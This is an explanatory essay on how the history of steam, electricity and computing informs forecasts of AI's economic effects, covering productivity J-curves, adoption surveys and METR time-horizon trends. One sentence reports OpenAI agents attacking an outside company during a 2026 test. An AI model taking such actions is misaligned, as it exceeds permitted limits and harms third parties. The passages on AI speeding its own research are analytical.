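David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling. American employers could hire high-school graduates who were easy to train, while Britain's apprenticeships were declining and nothing was replacing them. Britain also had an overvalued currency and was losing export markets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of schooling. But it shows that two countries can adopt the same technology to the same degree and get very different gains from it. The share of factories with motors, or of offices with AI, is therefore a poor guide to the size of the payoff.

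### Steam took longer still

Watt patented his separate condenser in 1769, but according to The Economist, steam did not overtake water as a source of industrial power until the 1830s in Britain and the 1860s in the United States. Steam's contribution to British productivity growth peaked after 1850.

That last finding comes from the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who used a method called growth accounting. It divides the growth of output per hour among its sources. The contribution of a type of equipment is

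share of national income earned by the equipment × growth in the equipment per hour worked.

Suppose the owners of steam engines earn 1% of national income from them, and steam power per hour worked grows by 5% a year. Steam then adds 0.01 × 5%, or 0.05 percentage points, to national growth. Crafts added a second term for efficiency gains, such as those in the railways, weighted by the size of the industry. A technology with a small share of the economy therefore adds little to growth, even if it improves quickly.

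Steam added little to productivity growth for decades. Crafts estimated in 2004 that it added at most about 0.02 percentage points a year to British productivity growth before 1830, and about 0.4 points a year between 1850 and 1870. According to Kishtainy, Crafts explains the delay by the small share of the economy that used steam early on. Engines also had to become much more economical with coal before they were worth buying where fuel was expensive. Another economic historian, Robert Allen, stresses a shortage of money to build factories and machines, which eased only as industrialists reinvested their profits.

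Growth accounting can measure steam's contribution through the engines people bought and the efficiency of the industries that used them, but it cannot easily trace inventions in other industries back to steam. Since economists define a general-purpose technology partly by the inventions it prompts elsewhere, the method may miss some of steam's most important effects. Its estimates of when steam affected growth are more reliable than its estimates of how much, because Britain had too little steam power in 1800 to have had a large effect on the whole economy.

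### Solow's computers and David's dynamos

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". American firms had been buying computers for thirty years, yet productivity had grown slowly since the early 1970s. Economists call this the Solow paradox.

The economic historian Paul David explained the delay by comparing the computer with the electric generator, or dynamo. David (1990) pointed out that Edison's lamp and first power stations were about as old in 1900 as the first memory chips and microprocessors were in 1990. In 1900 electric motors drove less than 5% of factory machinery, and their share took about two more decades to reach half. Someone looking for electricity's effects on productivity in 1900 would have been disappointed too.

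The numbers made the comparison reasonable. David and Wright cite estimates that computers provided no more than 1.5% of the services American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and that the share had reached 13.8% by 1990. When Solow made his remark, computers were on many desks but were still a modest part of the country's equipment.

American productivity then recovered in the mid-1990s, and many people concluded that David had predicted it. His own claim was more cautious. *Computer and Dynamo*, a longer version of his argument, stresses that the path from one technology to another depends on events and decisions along the way. In 1999 he and Wright wrote more bluntly that the history of electricity showed it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but could not show that a surge had to come, when it would come, or what shape it would take. They thought statistical resemblances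 between the two cases were more likely to be coincidences than signs of the same mechanism.

The eventual surge was short. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel estimated in 2013 how much information technology contributed to it, counting both the equipment firms bought and efficiency gains in the industry that made the equipment.

| Average per year | 1974–1995 | 1995–2004 | 2004–2012 |
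|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in US output per hour | 1.56% | 3.06% | 1.56% |
| Contribution of information technology | 0.77 points | 1.50 points | 0.64 points |

Information technology accounts for about half of the acceleration in 1995 and a little more than half of the slowdown that followed. The first column also makes Solow's paradox look less strange. During the years he was complaining about, computers and related equipment already contributed nearly twice as much to American growth as steam, at its peak, had contributed to Britain's. Overall growth was low because everything else contributed little. Kishtainy notes that the economic gains from information technology came much faster than those from steam, and were larger.

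Krugman grants that electrification helped economists understand the delayed payoff from computers, but he wants forecasters to weigh the short computer boom as well. That boom lasted about ten years, whereas people who rely on electrification alone tend to expect a large and lasting payoff once it arrives. He also says that productivity grew very fast in the decades after the Second World War without any radical new technology behind it, which would mean that productivity can rise for reasons that have little to do with the latest invention. David and Wright connect the post-war growth more closely to electrification. They say that the surge of the 1920s in many ways began the period of high growth that lasted into the 1970s. If they are right, the gains from electricity lasted half a century.

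Economists still disagree about why the computer boom ended. One explanation is that much of the gain came from a single round of reorganisation. The McKinsey Global Institute found in 2001 that six industries accounted for nearly all of the net acceleration in productivity growth since 1995, a pattern closer to Harberger's "mushrooms" than his "yeast". They included retailing and wholesaling, where Walmart and its competitors had used computers to manage stock far more efficiently. Once every large retailer had done so, the industry was permanently more productive, but its productivity growth slowed again.

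Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* that an ordinary innovation raises growth only while it spreads. To keep growth high, a technology has to keep improving and prompting new inventions, or make research more efficient. They find "suggestive evidence" that generative AI, which produces text and images, does both. But information technology also kept improving after 2004, and people kept finding new uses for it, yet productivity growth fell by half.

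### The productivity J-curve

Reorganisation delays the gains from a new technology and can also make productivity appear to fall at first. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called this pattern the "productivity J-curve" in a 2021 paper, because measured productivity dips before it rises, like the letter J.

The dip comes from how statisticians count investment. They record a firm's purchase of a machine as an investment. Employees who spend months redesigning procedures, learning a system and cleaning up data also create something of lasting value, but nearly all of that effort appears in the statistics only as a cost.

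Suppose a firm has 100 units of effort a year and normally makes 100 units of goods. For two years it diverts 5 units of effort to reorganising its work around a new technology. In the third year all 100 units of effort go back into production, and the new way of working raises output to 110.

| | Before | While reorganising | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Effort spent on reorganisation | 0 | 5 | 0 |
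| Goods produced | 100 | 95 | 110 |
| Measured productivity | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.10 |
| Productivity with reorganisation counted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |

While the firm reorganises, its staff work as well as ever, and they produce 95 units of goods and 5 units of new procedures. Nobody counts the procedures, so measured productivity falls by 5%.

Afterwards the statistics err the other way. The firm now relies on an asset that it spent 10 units of effort to build, and this asset costs something to use, just as a machine does. If wear and the return its owners require come to 2 units a year, the firm's true inputs are 102, and

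110 ÷ 102 ≈ 1.08.

An official who compares the third year with the second sees a 16% improvement, but the true figure is 8%. Measured productivity is generally too low while firms are rapidly increasing their spending on such uncounted assets, and too high when that spending levels off and firms are using the assets they have already built.

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that the level of American total factor productivity in 2017 would have been about 16% higher than the official figure if the statistics had included the uncounted investment that went with computers and software. They thought the effect of uncounted investment in AI was already present but still small.

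People can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing result. A firm that puts 5 units of effort into a reorganisation that fails also sees its measured productivity fall by 5%, so for the first two years it looks the same as the successful firm in the table. Low productivity after a wave of investment is therefore no evidence that a boom is coming. Testing the theory requires measuring the uncounted investment directly or waiting to see whether productivity rises.

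### How widely people use AI

By October 2025, 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI. Estimates of AI use at work, however, vary so widely that some survey supports almost any view of it. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, and Baily and colleagues between them cite most of the American figures.

| Survey | Who counts as a user | Date | Share |
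|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | Firms that use AI | November 2025 | 88% |
| US Census Bureau | Firms that use AI in any business function | October 2026 | 24% |
| Gallup | Workers who have used AI at work | Late 2025 | 50% |
| Gallup | Workers who use it daily | Late 2025 | 13% |
| Bick, Blandin and Deming | Employed adults who use generative AI for their job | Spring 2026 | 45% |
| Pew Research Center | Workers who use AI for at least some of their work | September 2025 | 21% |

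The surveys' results differ mostly because they cover firms of different sizes. The Census Bureau surveys a representative sample, and nearly all American firms are small. McKinsey surveys mainly large corporations, which use AI far more. The Census figure better describes the typical firm, but it gives a shop with three employees as much weight as a bank with a hundred thousand, so it understates how much of the economy has access to AI.

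The wording of the survey question matters almost as much. Until October 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and the share that said yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to 10%. In November it began asking about use in any business function, and the share was 17%. A chart that joins the two series shows a jump in adoption that did not happen. On the broader question alone, the share rose by 7 percentage points in eleven months, which is still fast.

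Esposito and Zhang compare AI with earlier technologies by counting the years from the first usable product of each. For AI they choose GPT-2, released in February 2019. Seven years later, 45% of employed Americans were using generative AI for work. The internet reached 42% about six years after it opened to commerce in 1995. Computers had reached only 25% of workers seven years after the first mass-market personal computers, and took sixteen years to reach 46%. Electric motors supplied a tenth of factory power eight years after a transmission line from Niagara Falls opened in 1896.

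These starting points are debatable. Hardly anybody could have used GPT-2 for office work, and if we count from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, AI reached the same level in about three and a half years. The count for electricity starts late, since factories had motors thirteen years before the Niagara line. Both corrections make AI look even faster. Esposito and Zhang work at micro1, a company that supplies AI developers with human experts, so they have an interest in the subject, but most of these figures come from government surveys and can be checked.

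AI has an advantage over factory electrification at the same stage because a worker can start using a chatbot without needing permission to rebuild anything. That also makes the comparison between their adoption figures misleading. The historical figure for motors is the share of machine-driving power they supplied, so it measures how much of the work electricity was doing. The Census counts a firm as an AI user whether it has automated half its customer service or asked a chatbot to improve a few letters. If the surveys measured the share of all working time in which AI does something useful, the figure would be far below 45%.

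### Trying a tool and reorganising around it

The mill at Taftville and the single-storey factories of the 1920s both used electricity, so a survey of which firms had motors would have put them in the same group. Most present uses of AI seem closer to Taftville. For example, an employee saves an hour by drafting a report with a chatbot, but the report still goes to the same people for approval on the same date, so the firm may gain nothing from the saved hour.

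A firm that reorganised would go further. It might remove some of the approvals, let software agents prepare routine work overnight, and have its staff check the results and handle unusual cases. Gallup's figures suggest that this was still uncommon in late 2025. Half of American workers had used AI at work, but only about a quarter of those used it every day, and it is hard to organise a job around a tool that isn't used daily. Baily and colleagues draw on case studies of four sectors in which companies were experimenting with generative AI. Programmers had adopted it quickly, but elsewhere regulation, a lack of skills and the cost of adoption often hindered its use, and some projects had disappointed.

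Private American investment in AI rose from $109 billion in 2024 to $286 billion in 2025, according to Stanford University's AI Index. These totals mostly record money that investors put into companies that build or sell AI. Esposito and Zhang cite the rise as complementary investment, the spending that users need to make before a technology pays off. But the money is closer to the cost of building power stations than to the cost of rearranging a factory to use electricity, so the figures do not establish how much reorganisation is under way.

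New firms may organise around a new technology sooner than old ones. Devine notes that utilities sold electric drive much more successfully to firms building new plants, because an old firm had to write off equipment that still worked. Esposito and Zhang calculate that by 1998, during the computer era, firms founded in 1978 or later provided 42% of American payroll jobs. They also cite two studies that found 10 to 20% more new firms in the industries where AI is most useful for starting a business. If firms built around AI take customers from those that merely use it, the economy could reorganise even while most existing companies change slowly. But new firms need years to grow. In official employment data up to early 2026, the industries most exposed to AI had not gained more jobs from new workplaces than other industries had.

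### Has the payoff begun?

The best evidence of a J-curve inside firms comes from an earlier kind of AI. In a 2025 study, Kristina McElheran and colleagues used Census records to follow American manufacturers that adopted AI for industrial purposes, such as inspecting products and predicting breakdowns, between 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell at first, by a little over one percentage point in a simple comparison and by much more in estimates that accounted for which firms chose to adopt. Older firms had the largest losses. Firms that adopted early went on to grow faster than similar firms that did not. This fits the J-curve well, but the study covers years before ChatGPT, and a manufacturer that installs cameras and sensors has to change more than an office that buys AI subscriptions.

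Studies of generative AI have found gains on particular tasks. In the best-known one, customer-support staff with an AI assistant resolved about 15% more problems an hour. The effects on whole jobs are harder to find. Esposito and Zhang cite a study of Danish administrative records by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, who found that two years after workers adopted chatbots, any average change in their earnings or recorded hours was smaller than 2%. Workers may have produced more in the same time, but apparently this had not yet led to higher pay or shorter hours.

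Brynjolfsson has made the strongest claim about the economy as a whole. In February 2026 he estimated that American output per hour had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly twice the average rate of the previous decade, and suggested that the rising part of the J-curve had begun. A few months later, Baily and colleagues still called AI's effect on productivity uncertain, and Kishtainy had judged it modest so far.

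A rough calculation shows why both positions are defensible. Suppose that the 13% of workers who used AI daily in late 2025 had each become 15% more productive, as in the customer-support study, and that occasional users had gained nothing. If they were otherwise typical workers, total output per hour would be

0.13 × 15% ≈ 2%

higher than without AI. Spread over the three years since ChatGPT appeared, that is about 0.65 percentage points a year, or half of the acceleration that Brynjolfsson reported. The true figure could be higher, since occasional users must gain something and the gains may have been concentrated in 2025. It could also be much lower, because many jobs are less suited to AI than customer support, and time that workers save does not always become extra output.

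Other causes could explain the rest, or all of it. American employers added very few jobs in 2025, and when firms stop hiring while sales keep growing, output per hour rises for a time, whatever tools the staff are using. Productivity also varies a lot from year to year, and official statisticians often revise the figures. The revival of the 1990s had lasted several years before most economists accepted it as real.

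Employment figures do little to show whether AI's payoff is coming sooner. Esposito and Zhang built a model of an economy that receives a large improvement in AI. If the improvement arrives all at once, total working hours fall by 4.6%. A drop that large would have been obvious in the data up to early 2026, but none appeared. If the improvement spreads over seven years, hours never fall by more than about 0.2%, which is too little to notice. Esposito and Zhang acknowledge that the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

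A better test would compare industries, as David and Wright did for the 1920s. If AI is behind the faster growth, productivity should have risen most where people use AI most, first in software and other information businesses, then in other industries as each reorganises. A similar rise in industries that hardly use AI would point to weak hiring or some other general cause.

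## How are the precedents turned into forecasts of AI?

Forecasters use the history of technology to predict AI in four main ways. Some extend AI's record of improvement as if it were a new Moore's law. Others match AI's milestones to those of electricity or computing and predict that AI will follow the same path from there. Many economists argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy because steam and electricity did. People who disagree about whether AI could make a sudden leap count how often other technologies have made one. Some of these forecasts predict what AI will be able to do and others predict when it will affect the economy, so they conflict less than they appear to.

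### A Moore's law for AI

AI's closest equivalent to Moore's chart comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* compares the two and calls it only a slight exaggeration to say that METR's chart is holding up the world's stock market. The chart plots the length of task each model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. This length, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human, is called the model's time horizon.

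METR wanted a scale that would outlast individual tests. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that models soon master any benchmark, and researchers then write a harder one whose scores they cannot compare with the old ones. METR combined three sets of tasks. The easiest take a software developer between one and 30 seconds, and on the hardest most experts can make progress if they have eight hours. People attempted the tasks first, and METR used their times as the measure of difficulty. It then tested each model and fitted a curve of the form

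chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (task length ÷ horizon)^*k*),

where *k* sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When the task is as long as the horizon, the chance is 50%.

In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, at 16 hours or more. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the investor and writer Ramez Naam, gives the model's 80% horizon as 4 hours. These two figures determine the curve, because an 80% chance of success requires (4 ÷ 16)^*k* to equal one quarter, which makes *k* about 1. If the same curve holds at higher standards, the model's 95% horizon is about 50 minutes (16 ÷ 19 of an hour) and its 99% horizon is less than ten minutes. A model that succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person two working days may therefore be dependable only for tasks that take a person a few minutes. The cognitive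 scientist Gary Marcus makes this complaint about METR's chart in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, and adds that the chart covers only software.

The longest horizons are also very uncertain, because a model that completes nearly every task leaves few failures from which to estimate its limit. Timothy Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a horizon of 4 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's range for the second figure is 5 to 66 hours. An increase from 4 minutes to 12 hours is seven and a half doublings in 35 months, or one every 4.7 months. The doubling time would be 5.6 months if the later horizon were 5 hours and 3.5 months if it were 66.

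Small differences in the doubling time soon produce very different forecasts. Starting from 16 hours, a forecaster who expects a doubling every four months gets

16 × 2^(12/4) = 128 hours

after a year. METR's first study, published in March 2025, found a doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that pace the answer is

16 × 2^(12/7) ≈ 52 hours.

After two years the forecasts are 1,024 and 172 hours, or roughly half a working year and one working month. The starting point was also uncertain, because METR warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours.

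METR released a new version of its time-horizon measure in November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on work relevant to AI research in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer and more open-ended tasks, and some abilities are still improving exponentially. Faisal (2026), citing a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling every 3.6 months. The new suite relies partly on estimates of how long people would need for the longest tasks, so the one-week figure is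 less certain than the older figures in minutes.

### From test results to real work

Extending the line for a year or two is a reasonable way to forecast how models will do on tasks like METR's. Inferring from those tasks how models will do at ordinary work is weaker. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists differences between the two that METR itself acknowledges. A computer can score every METR task, so there is little room for judgement. The model deals with no other people or AI agents, rarely has to conserve resources, and seldom faces consequences for a mistake. Witkin also objects that the human completion times come from a small and unrepresentative group.

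A computer cannot check a research direction as it can check a program. In its November update, METR tested models' judgement directly by asking them to design new evaluations of AI, and its own staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Naam has the most damaging evidence against the forecasts, taken from the AI companies' own records. On real work inside the companies, AI completes 80% of tasks that would take a person about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. Forecasters who extend METR's trend by using Epoch AI's Capabilities Index expect AI to achieve the same success rate on tasks 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of the gap arises because METR times a generally skilled programmer, while an expert who already knows the work might be up to ten times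 faster. Dividing the forecast task lengths by ten still leaves them three to four times as long as those in the companies' records.

A thirty-three-fold gap is about five doublings. If it stayed constant, real work would lag the forecast by only about 20 months, at one doubling every four months. But Naam also finds that OpenAI's horizon on real work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. If that continues, the lag will keep growing. However, four months is a short period, and the tasks researchers give their AI are not a representative sample of their work. Naam also had to adjust OpenAI's figure upwards to account for ambiguous or impossible requests.

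The slope of a trend can also change. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and estimated that in October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. Luisa Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the true figure could be from 1.3 to three times. Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published version. In 1975 Moore predicted a slowdown in his own trend by asking which of its causes could continue. A line through METR's results does not separate the causes, so it can't be used to predict a speedup or slowdown in this way.

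### The price of a given answer

Altman prefers a trend in price, claiming that a given level of AI becomes ten times cheaper each year. PC Gamer's *OpenAI boss suggests there's the equivalent of Moore's law for AI* quotes him calling this "unbelievably stronger" than Moore's law, which he gives as a doubling every 18 months. Over five years, his trend would make a given level of AI 100,000 times cheaper, while doubling every 18 months would give about a tenfold improvement.

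Two studies from 2025 disagree about how fast AI prices are falling. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI tracked the price of the cheapest model that could reach a fixed score on a benchmark. It fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score. The price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found a fall of only five- to tenfold a year for leading models. They attributed about threefold a year to better algorithms, after allowing for cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. Altman's figure is therefore near the bottom of the first range and at the top of the second.

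The steepest price falls in Cottier's study come from short, recent periods. A single cheap new model can cut the price of a given score by nine-tenths in a month, which works out to an enormous yearly rate. Developers also train for particular benchmarks, which lowers the price of those scores more than the price of other work. Hardware alone improves much more slowly. Baily and colleagues compare a $349 graphics chip from 2007 with a $299 one from 2024 that does 50 times as many calculations a second. The price of a calculation fell 59-fold in 17 years, or about 1.3-fold a year.

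The weak step in a price forecast is holding the level of performance fixed, because few firms still want the model of three years ago, however cheap it has become. Newer models also do much more computing to answer. If the price of a token falls tenfold but a reasoning model writes 30 times as many, the answer costs three times as much. And a seller that wants market share can charge less than its costs for a while, so a falling price does not always mean that AI has become cheaper to supply.

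### Putting technologies on one clock

Calendar matching starts from dates instead of measurements. In their November 2026 paper, Esposito and Zhang give each technology up to three milestones. The first is the breakthrough, which they date to 1879–1882 for electricity (from Edison's lamp to Pearl Street), 1971 for computing (the microprocessor) and 2012 for AI (AlexNet). The second is the first usable product, from which they count adoption. They date it to 1896 for electricity (the Niagara line), 1977 for computing (the first mass-market personal computers) and 2019 for AI (GPT-2). The third is a mass standard, which computing reached in 1981 with the IBM PC and AI reached in 2022 with ChatGPT.

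By this measure, AI looks much like computing. Both took about six years to get from breakthrough to product and about four more to reach a mass standard. AI has spread much faster at home. Between 39 and 45% of American adults were using generative AI five or six years after GPT-2. Personal computers took 22 years to reach that share of households, and electric service took 26. Part of the difference is that households had to buy a computer or have their walls wired, whereas most people already owned a device they could use to access a chatbot.

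A reader can easily use the clock to date a productivity boom, though Esposito and Zhang do not. American productivity surged from about 1920, as factories electrified, and again from 1995, as firms computerised. The table applies the delays before these surges to AI.

| Clock starts at | Delay in computing | Date implied for AI | Delay in electricity | Date implied for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
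| Breakthrough | 24 years | 2036 | 38 years | 2050 |
| First usable product | 18 years | 2037 | 24 years | 2043 |
| Mass standard | 14 years | 2036 | No date given | – |

The three dates from computing agree almost perfectly, which makes the forecast look more solid than it is. They agree because Esposito and Zhang chose milestones with the same gaps between them in both histories, so matching one pair of milestones nearly matches the others.

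Starting the count in 1971 is the weak step. Computing took 10 years to reach a mass standard from the microprocessor but 34 years from the transistor of 1947, which has at least as good a claim to be the breakthrough. Baily and colleagues start from the transistor, noting that it and the fundamentals of system design existed by the end of the 1940s and that the productivity surge came some fifty years later. To apply that delay to AI, a forecaster has to choose the event that corresponds to the transistor. A delay of 48 years puts AI's surge in 2006 if that event is the perceptron of 1958, and in 2065 if it is the transformer of 2017. Nothing in the history of computing shows which event to use.

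### Slow because its predecessors were slow

The economist Robin Hanson expects decades to pass before AI noticeably changes economic growth or the share of people in work. His Overcoming Bias post *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow* (GPT stands for general-purpose technology) bases this forecast on the diffusion lags of earlier technologies. To profit from steam, electricity and personal computers, firms had to reorganise their work and build complementary capital, and Hanson sees no reason why AI should be different. He also recalls the internet boom of the late 1990s, when enthusiasts said that a new economy had made the old rules obsolete. Economists such as Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian replied that the old principles explained most of the new economy, and Hanson thinks they were basically right. The internet did change a great deal, but much later than its enthusiasts expected.

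Hanson was an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993 and admits he believed the hype of the time. By his count, share prices and enthusiasm for automation have risen together four times since 1900. Three of those booms ended around 1929, 1973 and 2000, and he expects the current one to end soon.

Hanson also says that he no longer follows the technical details closely and does not need to. This protects him from being carried away by each new model, but it also leaves his forecast resting entirely on AI being typical of its class, so no fact about AI itself could change it. Andrew McAfee, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, accepts the same history but thinks generative AI will work faster, because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson answers that adding economic value takes much more than that. Surveys of AI at work support both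 men up to a point, since people took up chatbots very quickly but firms have been slow to reorganise around them.

The historical lags, though all measured in decades, also became shorter with each technology. Steam's contribution to British growth became large about 81 years after Watt's patent. The delay was 38 years for electricity, counting from Pearl Street, and 24 years for computers, counting from the microprocessor. Each delay was between about half and two-thirds of the one before. If that pattern continued, the next would last 11 to 15 years, which would put AI's effect between 2023 and 2027, counting from AlexNet. Three delays with debatable starting points are too few to establish a general rule. But Hanson relies on the same cases, and a forecaster who takes the shortening into account will expect a large effect from AI much sooner than one who considers only that all three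 delays lasted decades.

The most influential case of this kind is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published in April 2025 by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. It argued that AI's largest economic and social effects would take decades because people and institutions adapt slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) reject many readers' interpretation of "normal" as "unimportant" and say that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. Powerful technologies routinely have effects nobody foresaw, as cars and social media did. Chatbots have already surprised most observers by becoming companions and feeding some users' delusions, while the widely predicted manipulation of elections has not appeared.

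Narayanan and Kapoor restate their thesis as a claim that a long chain of events connects an improvement in AI with its effect on society. Benefits and harms come when people deploy AI, not when developers build it, so firms and governments can intervene at many points. The two say this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because many limits on what it can do lie outside the system. For instance, a better model would still need a hospital's permission to treat patients. They do not claim to forecast indefinitely far ahead. Someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, they write, could usefully have planned for an industrial world but could not have predicted electricity or computers.

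Narayanan and Kapoor describe this as a very weak claim, one that many readers find almost tautological. It is easy to defend, since nearly everyone can agree that deployment comes between invention and effect, but it is hard to forecast with. To forecast "decades", one also has to show that each step will stay slow when AI can do some of the work, such as rewriting a firm's software so that AI can use it. The line between development and deployment is also less clear than their summary suggests. The OpenAI agents that attacked an outside company in 2026 were taking part in a test, and no customer had deployed them. However, a secure test environment is an external safeguard, which is the kind of control Narayanan and Kapoor want people to work on.

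Baily and colleagues instead use the precedents to infer how long generative AI's benefits will last, based on the kind of technology it is. Their evidence that it makes research more efficient includes a 50% rise in AI-related patents after 2018 and a sudden increase in 2023 in the number of listed companies that mention AI together with research or discovery. The forecast depends on research teams now discovering more for the same money, but these figures show only that researchers are interested in AI and are using it.

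Baily and colleagues expect a noteworthy rise in productivity but list five reasons for caution, two of which get little attention elsewhere. The first is that companies are making irreversible investments in data centres and power stations based on a forecast. When such forecasts have been wrong in the past, the resulting glut has done substantial harm. The second is that earlier digital technology still contributes to growth, but its contribution may be fading. Information technology added about 0.6 percentage points a year to American productivity growth between 2004 and 2012. If a contribution of that size disappeared and generative AI added the same amount, the growth rate would stay the same even though AI had been a great success.

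### Counting jumps

The remaining method is to estimate how often technologies leap ahead of their trend. People use it mainly in the argument over whether powerful AI will arrive gradually, with time to adjust, or abruptly. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano made an influential case for gradual change. He argued that many competitors are trying to build useful AI, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of any transformative system first. Large jumps are rare in other technologies, which supports his argument. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned of an abrupt change, argues instead from evolution that human brains are only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and have a similar design, yet humans went to the Moon.

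A base rate has to match the question. AI Impacts found a large, robust jump in 32% of the trends it examined, and Sempere's less selective sample suggested something nearer 8%. Both are chances over a whole record. Suppose the typical record covers a century and a jump is equally likely at any time. The chance of one in a given decade is then

1 − 0.68^(1/10) ≈ 4%

on the first figure, and below 1% on the second. A forecaster who quotes 32% as the chance that AI will jump in the next ten years is overstating it about eightfold.

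Researchers follow AI on dozens of measures, though. With 50 unrelated measures, the chance that at least one of them jumps within the decade is

1 − 0.68^(50/10) ≈ 85%,

or 34% with the lower base rate. Real measures of AI tend to move together, which brings both numbers down. Still, the same history makes a jump in any particular measure unlikely and a jump somewhere quite likely, so people on both sides can cite it accurately.

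The choice of reference class is an obvious weakness, since AI resembles software more than it resembles bridges, and evolution may not belong in the class at all. The definition of a jump is a less obvious one. AI Impacts counted only jumps worth at least ten years of earlier progress. If time horizons double every four months, ten years of progress is 30 doublings, or a factor of about a billion, so a model's horizon would have to jump from 16 hours to about two million years to count. AI could go from a day's work to a year's work between one model and the next, which would shock almost everybody, and AI Impacts would not count it as a discontinuity. Christiano's definition of gradual change also allows for very fast change. It requires only that the world economy double over some four-year period before it first doubles in a single year, and doubling in four years means growth of 19%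 a year.

### How such forecasts have turned out

People were extrapolating technological trends before the transistor was invented. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025), the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal output and concluded in 1909 that by 2025 progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity". The best-known modern forecast of this kind is by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who works on AI at Google. He accepts that each technology follows an S-curve and levels off, but argues that a steeper curve always follows, so progress as a whole stays exponential. He expects human and artificial intelligence to merge in the mid-2040s.

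Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, replied that anything subject to competition eventually reaches a limit, including progress as a whole. He thinks Kurzweil is looking at the middle of one large S-curve. Kurzweil answers that they disagree only about when the curves will flatten. An S-curve looks exponential at first, so no one can tell from the data they share which of them is right.

Modis's method has failed at least one fair test. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to level off at about 72%. American use has since reached about 92% and is still rising. Modis had called his number notional and recognised that later data could change it. But he mistook a temporary slowdown for the ceiling in an almost ideal case for an S-curve, since a share of the population cannot exceed 100%, while progress in general has no known maximum.

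Fisher and Severini conclude that disputes over AI's future rest mainly on assumptions about history rather than on technical facts. One side assumes that past acceleration will continue, and the other that it will run into bottlenecks. Each has to decide how much of the past is relevant, and no experiment can settle the question. This describes Kurzweil and Modis very well, but it fits the newer forecasts less well, because many of them concern a named test and a date, so people can check them.

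When forecasts of AI's performance on benchmarks have been checked, they have often proved too low. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of how well the best model would do a year later on MATH, a set of competition math problems. The forecasters expected about 13%, and the best model scored about 50%. A machine reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI specialists had expected this around 2030, and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had expected it in 2035.

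Even METR's exponential trend was too low. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a time horizon of about an hour. Doubling every seven months from there gives six and a half hours by September 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. If the report that Astra's horizon was a working week is right, the true figure was about six times as long.

Forecasters have also expected too much. According to Naam, *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, had models completing tasks by late 2026 that would take people months. A working week is well short of that, and the records from inside OpenAI and Google are shorter still. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, had described in 2021 what AI would look like by 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call his technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say that his predictions about society were mostly in the wrong direction,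 and that he has conceded this. One forecaster's record proves little, but it is what one would expect if test results follow trends and social effects depend on what millions of people decide to do.

No forecast of when AI will match people at most work has yet reached its target date, so nobody can say whose method is well calibrated. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report from the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted under human direction. The forecasts are also unstable. In the latest large survey of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. Changing the wording of the question while keeping the definition the same can move the answer by ten to 15 years.

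## What is different about AI?

Forecasts based on steam, electricity and the transistor can go wrong if the factors that set the pace of those technologies are different for AI. The most important difference would be AI's ability to do some of the research that improves it. If each improvement lets AI do more of this research, progress could keep speeding up even with the same number of human researchers.

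### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

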